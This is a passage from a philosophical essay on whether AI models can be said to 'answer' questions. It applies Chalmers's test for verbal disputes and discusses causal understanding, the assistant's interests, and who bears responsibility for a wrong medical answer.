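None of these views gives the user a reason to doubt that Armstrong was first. On all of them, the user can learn this from the reply if replies of this kind are reliable, and the evidence for their reliability is the same whichever view is right.

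Chalmers proposed a way to test whether a dispute is only about a word, which is to stop using the word and see what disagreement remains. Suppose two people agree about how an assistant's reply depends on the facts, what the assistant will do if someone challenges it, and whether a mistake could harm it. If they still argue about whether it "answered", they are arguing about the word. People say that an encyclopedia answered their question, and in that loose sense even a base model can answer one. In a stricter sense, which English also allows, only someone who takes responsibility for a reply can answer.

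Some disagreements remain after the test. Whether models understand causes is a factual question, and if Tiehen is right, they will fail in ways that people don't. Whether an assistant has interests affects how we should treat it. Responsibility also matters, more for a question about whether two medicines are safe to take together than for the Moon question. Alice could blame Bob if he carelessly gave her a wrong answer about the medicines, but if the answer came from an assistant that can't be sanctioned, as some views hold, she would have to look for someone else to hold responsible, such as the company that offered it for medical advice.
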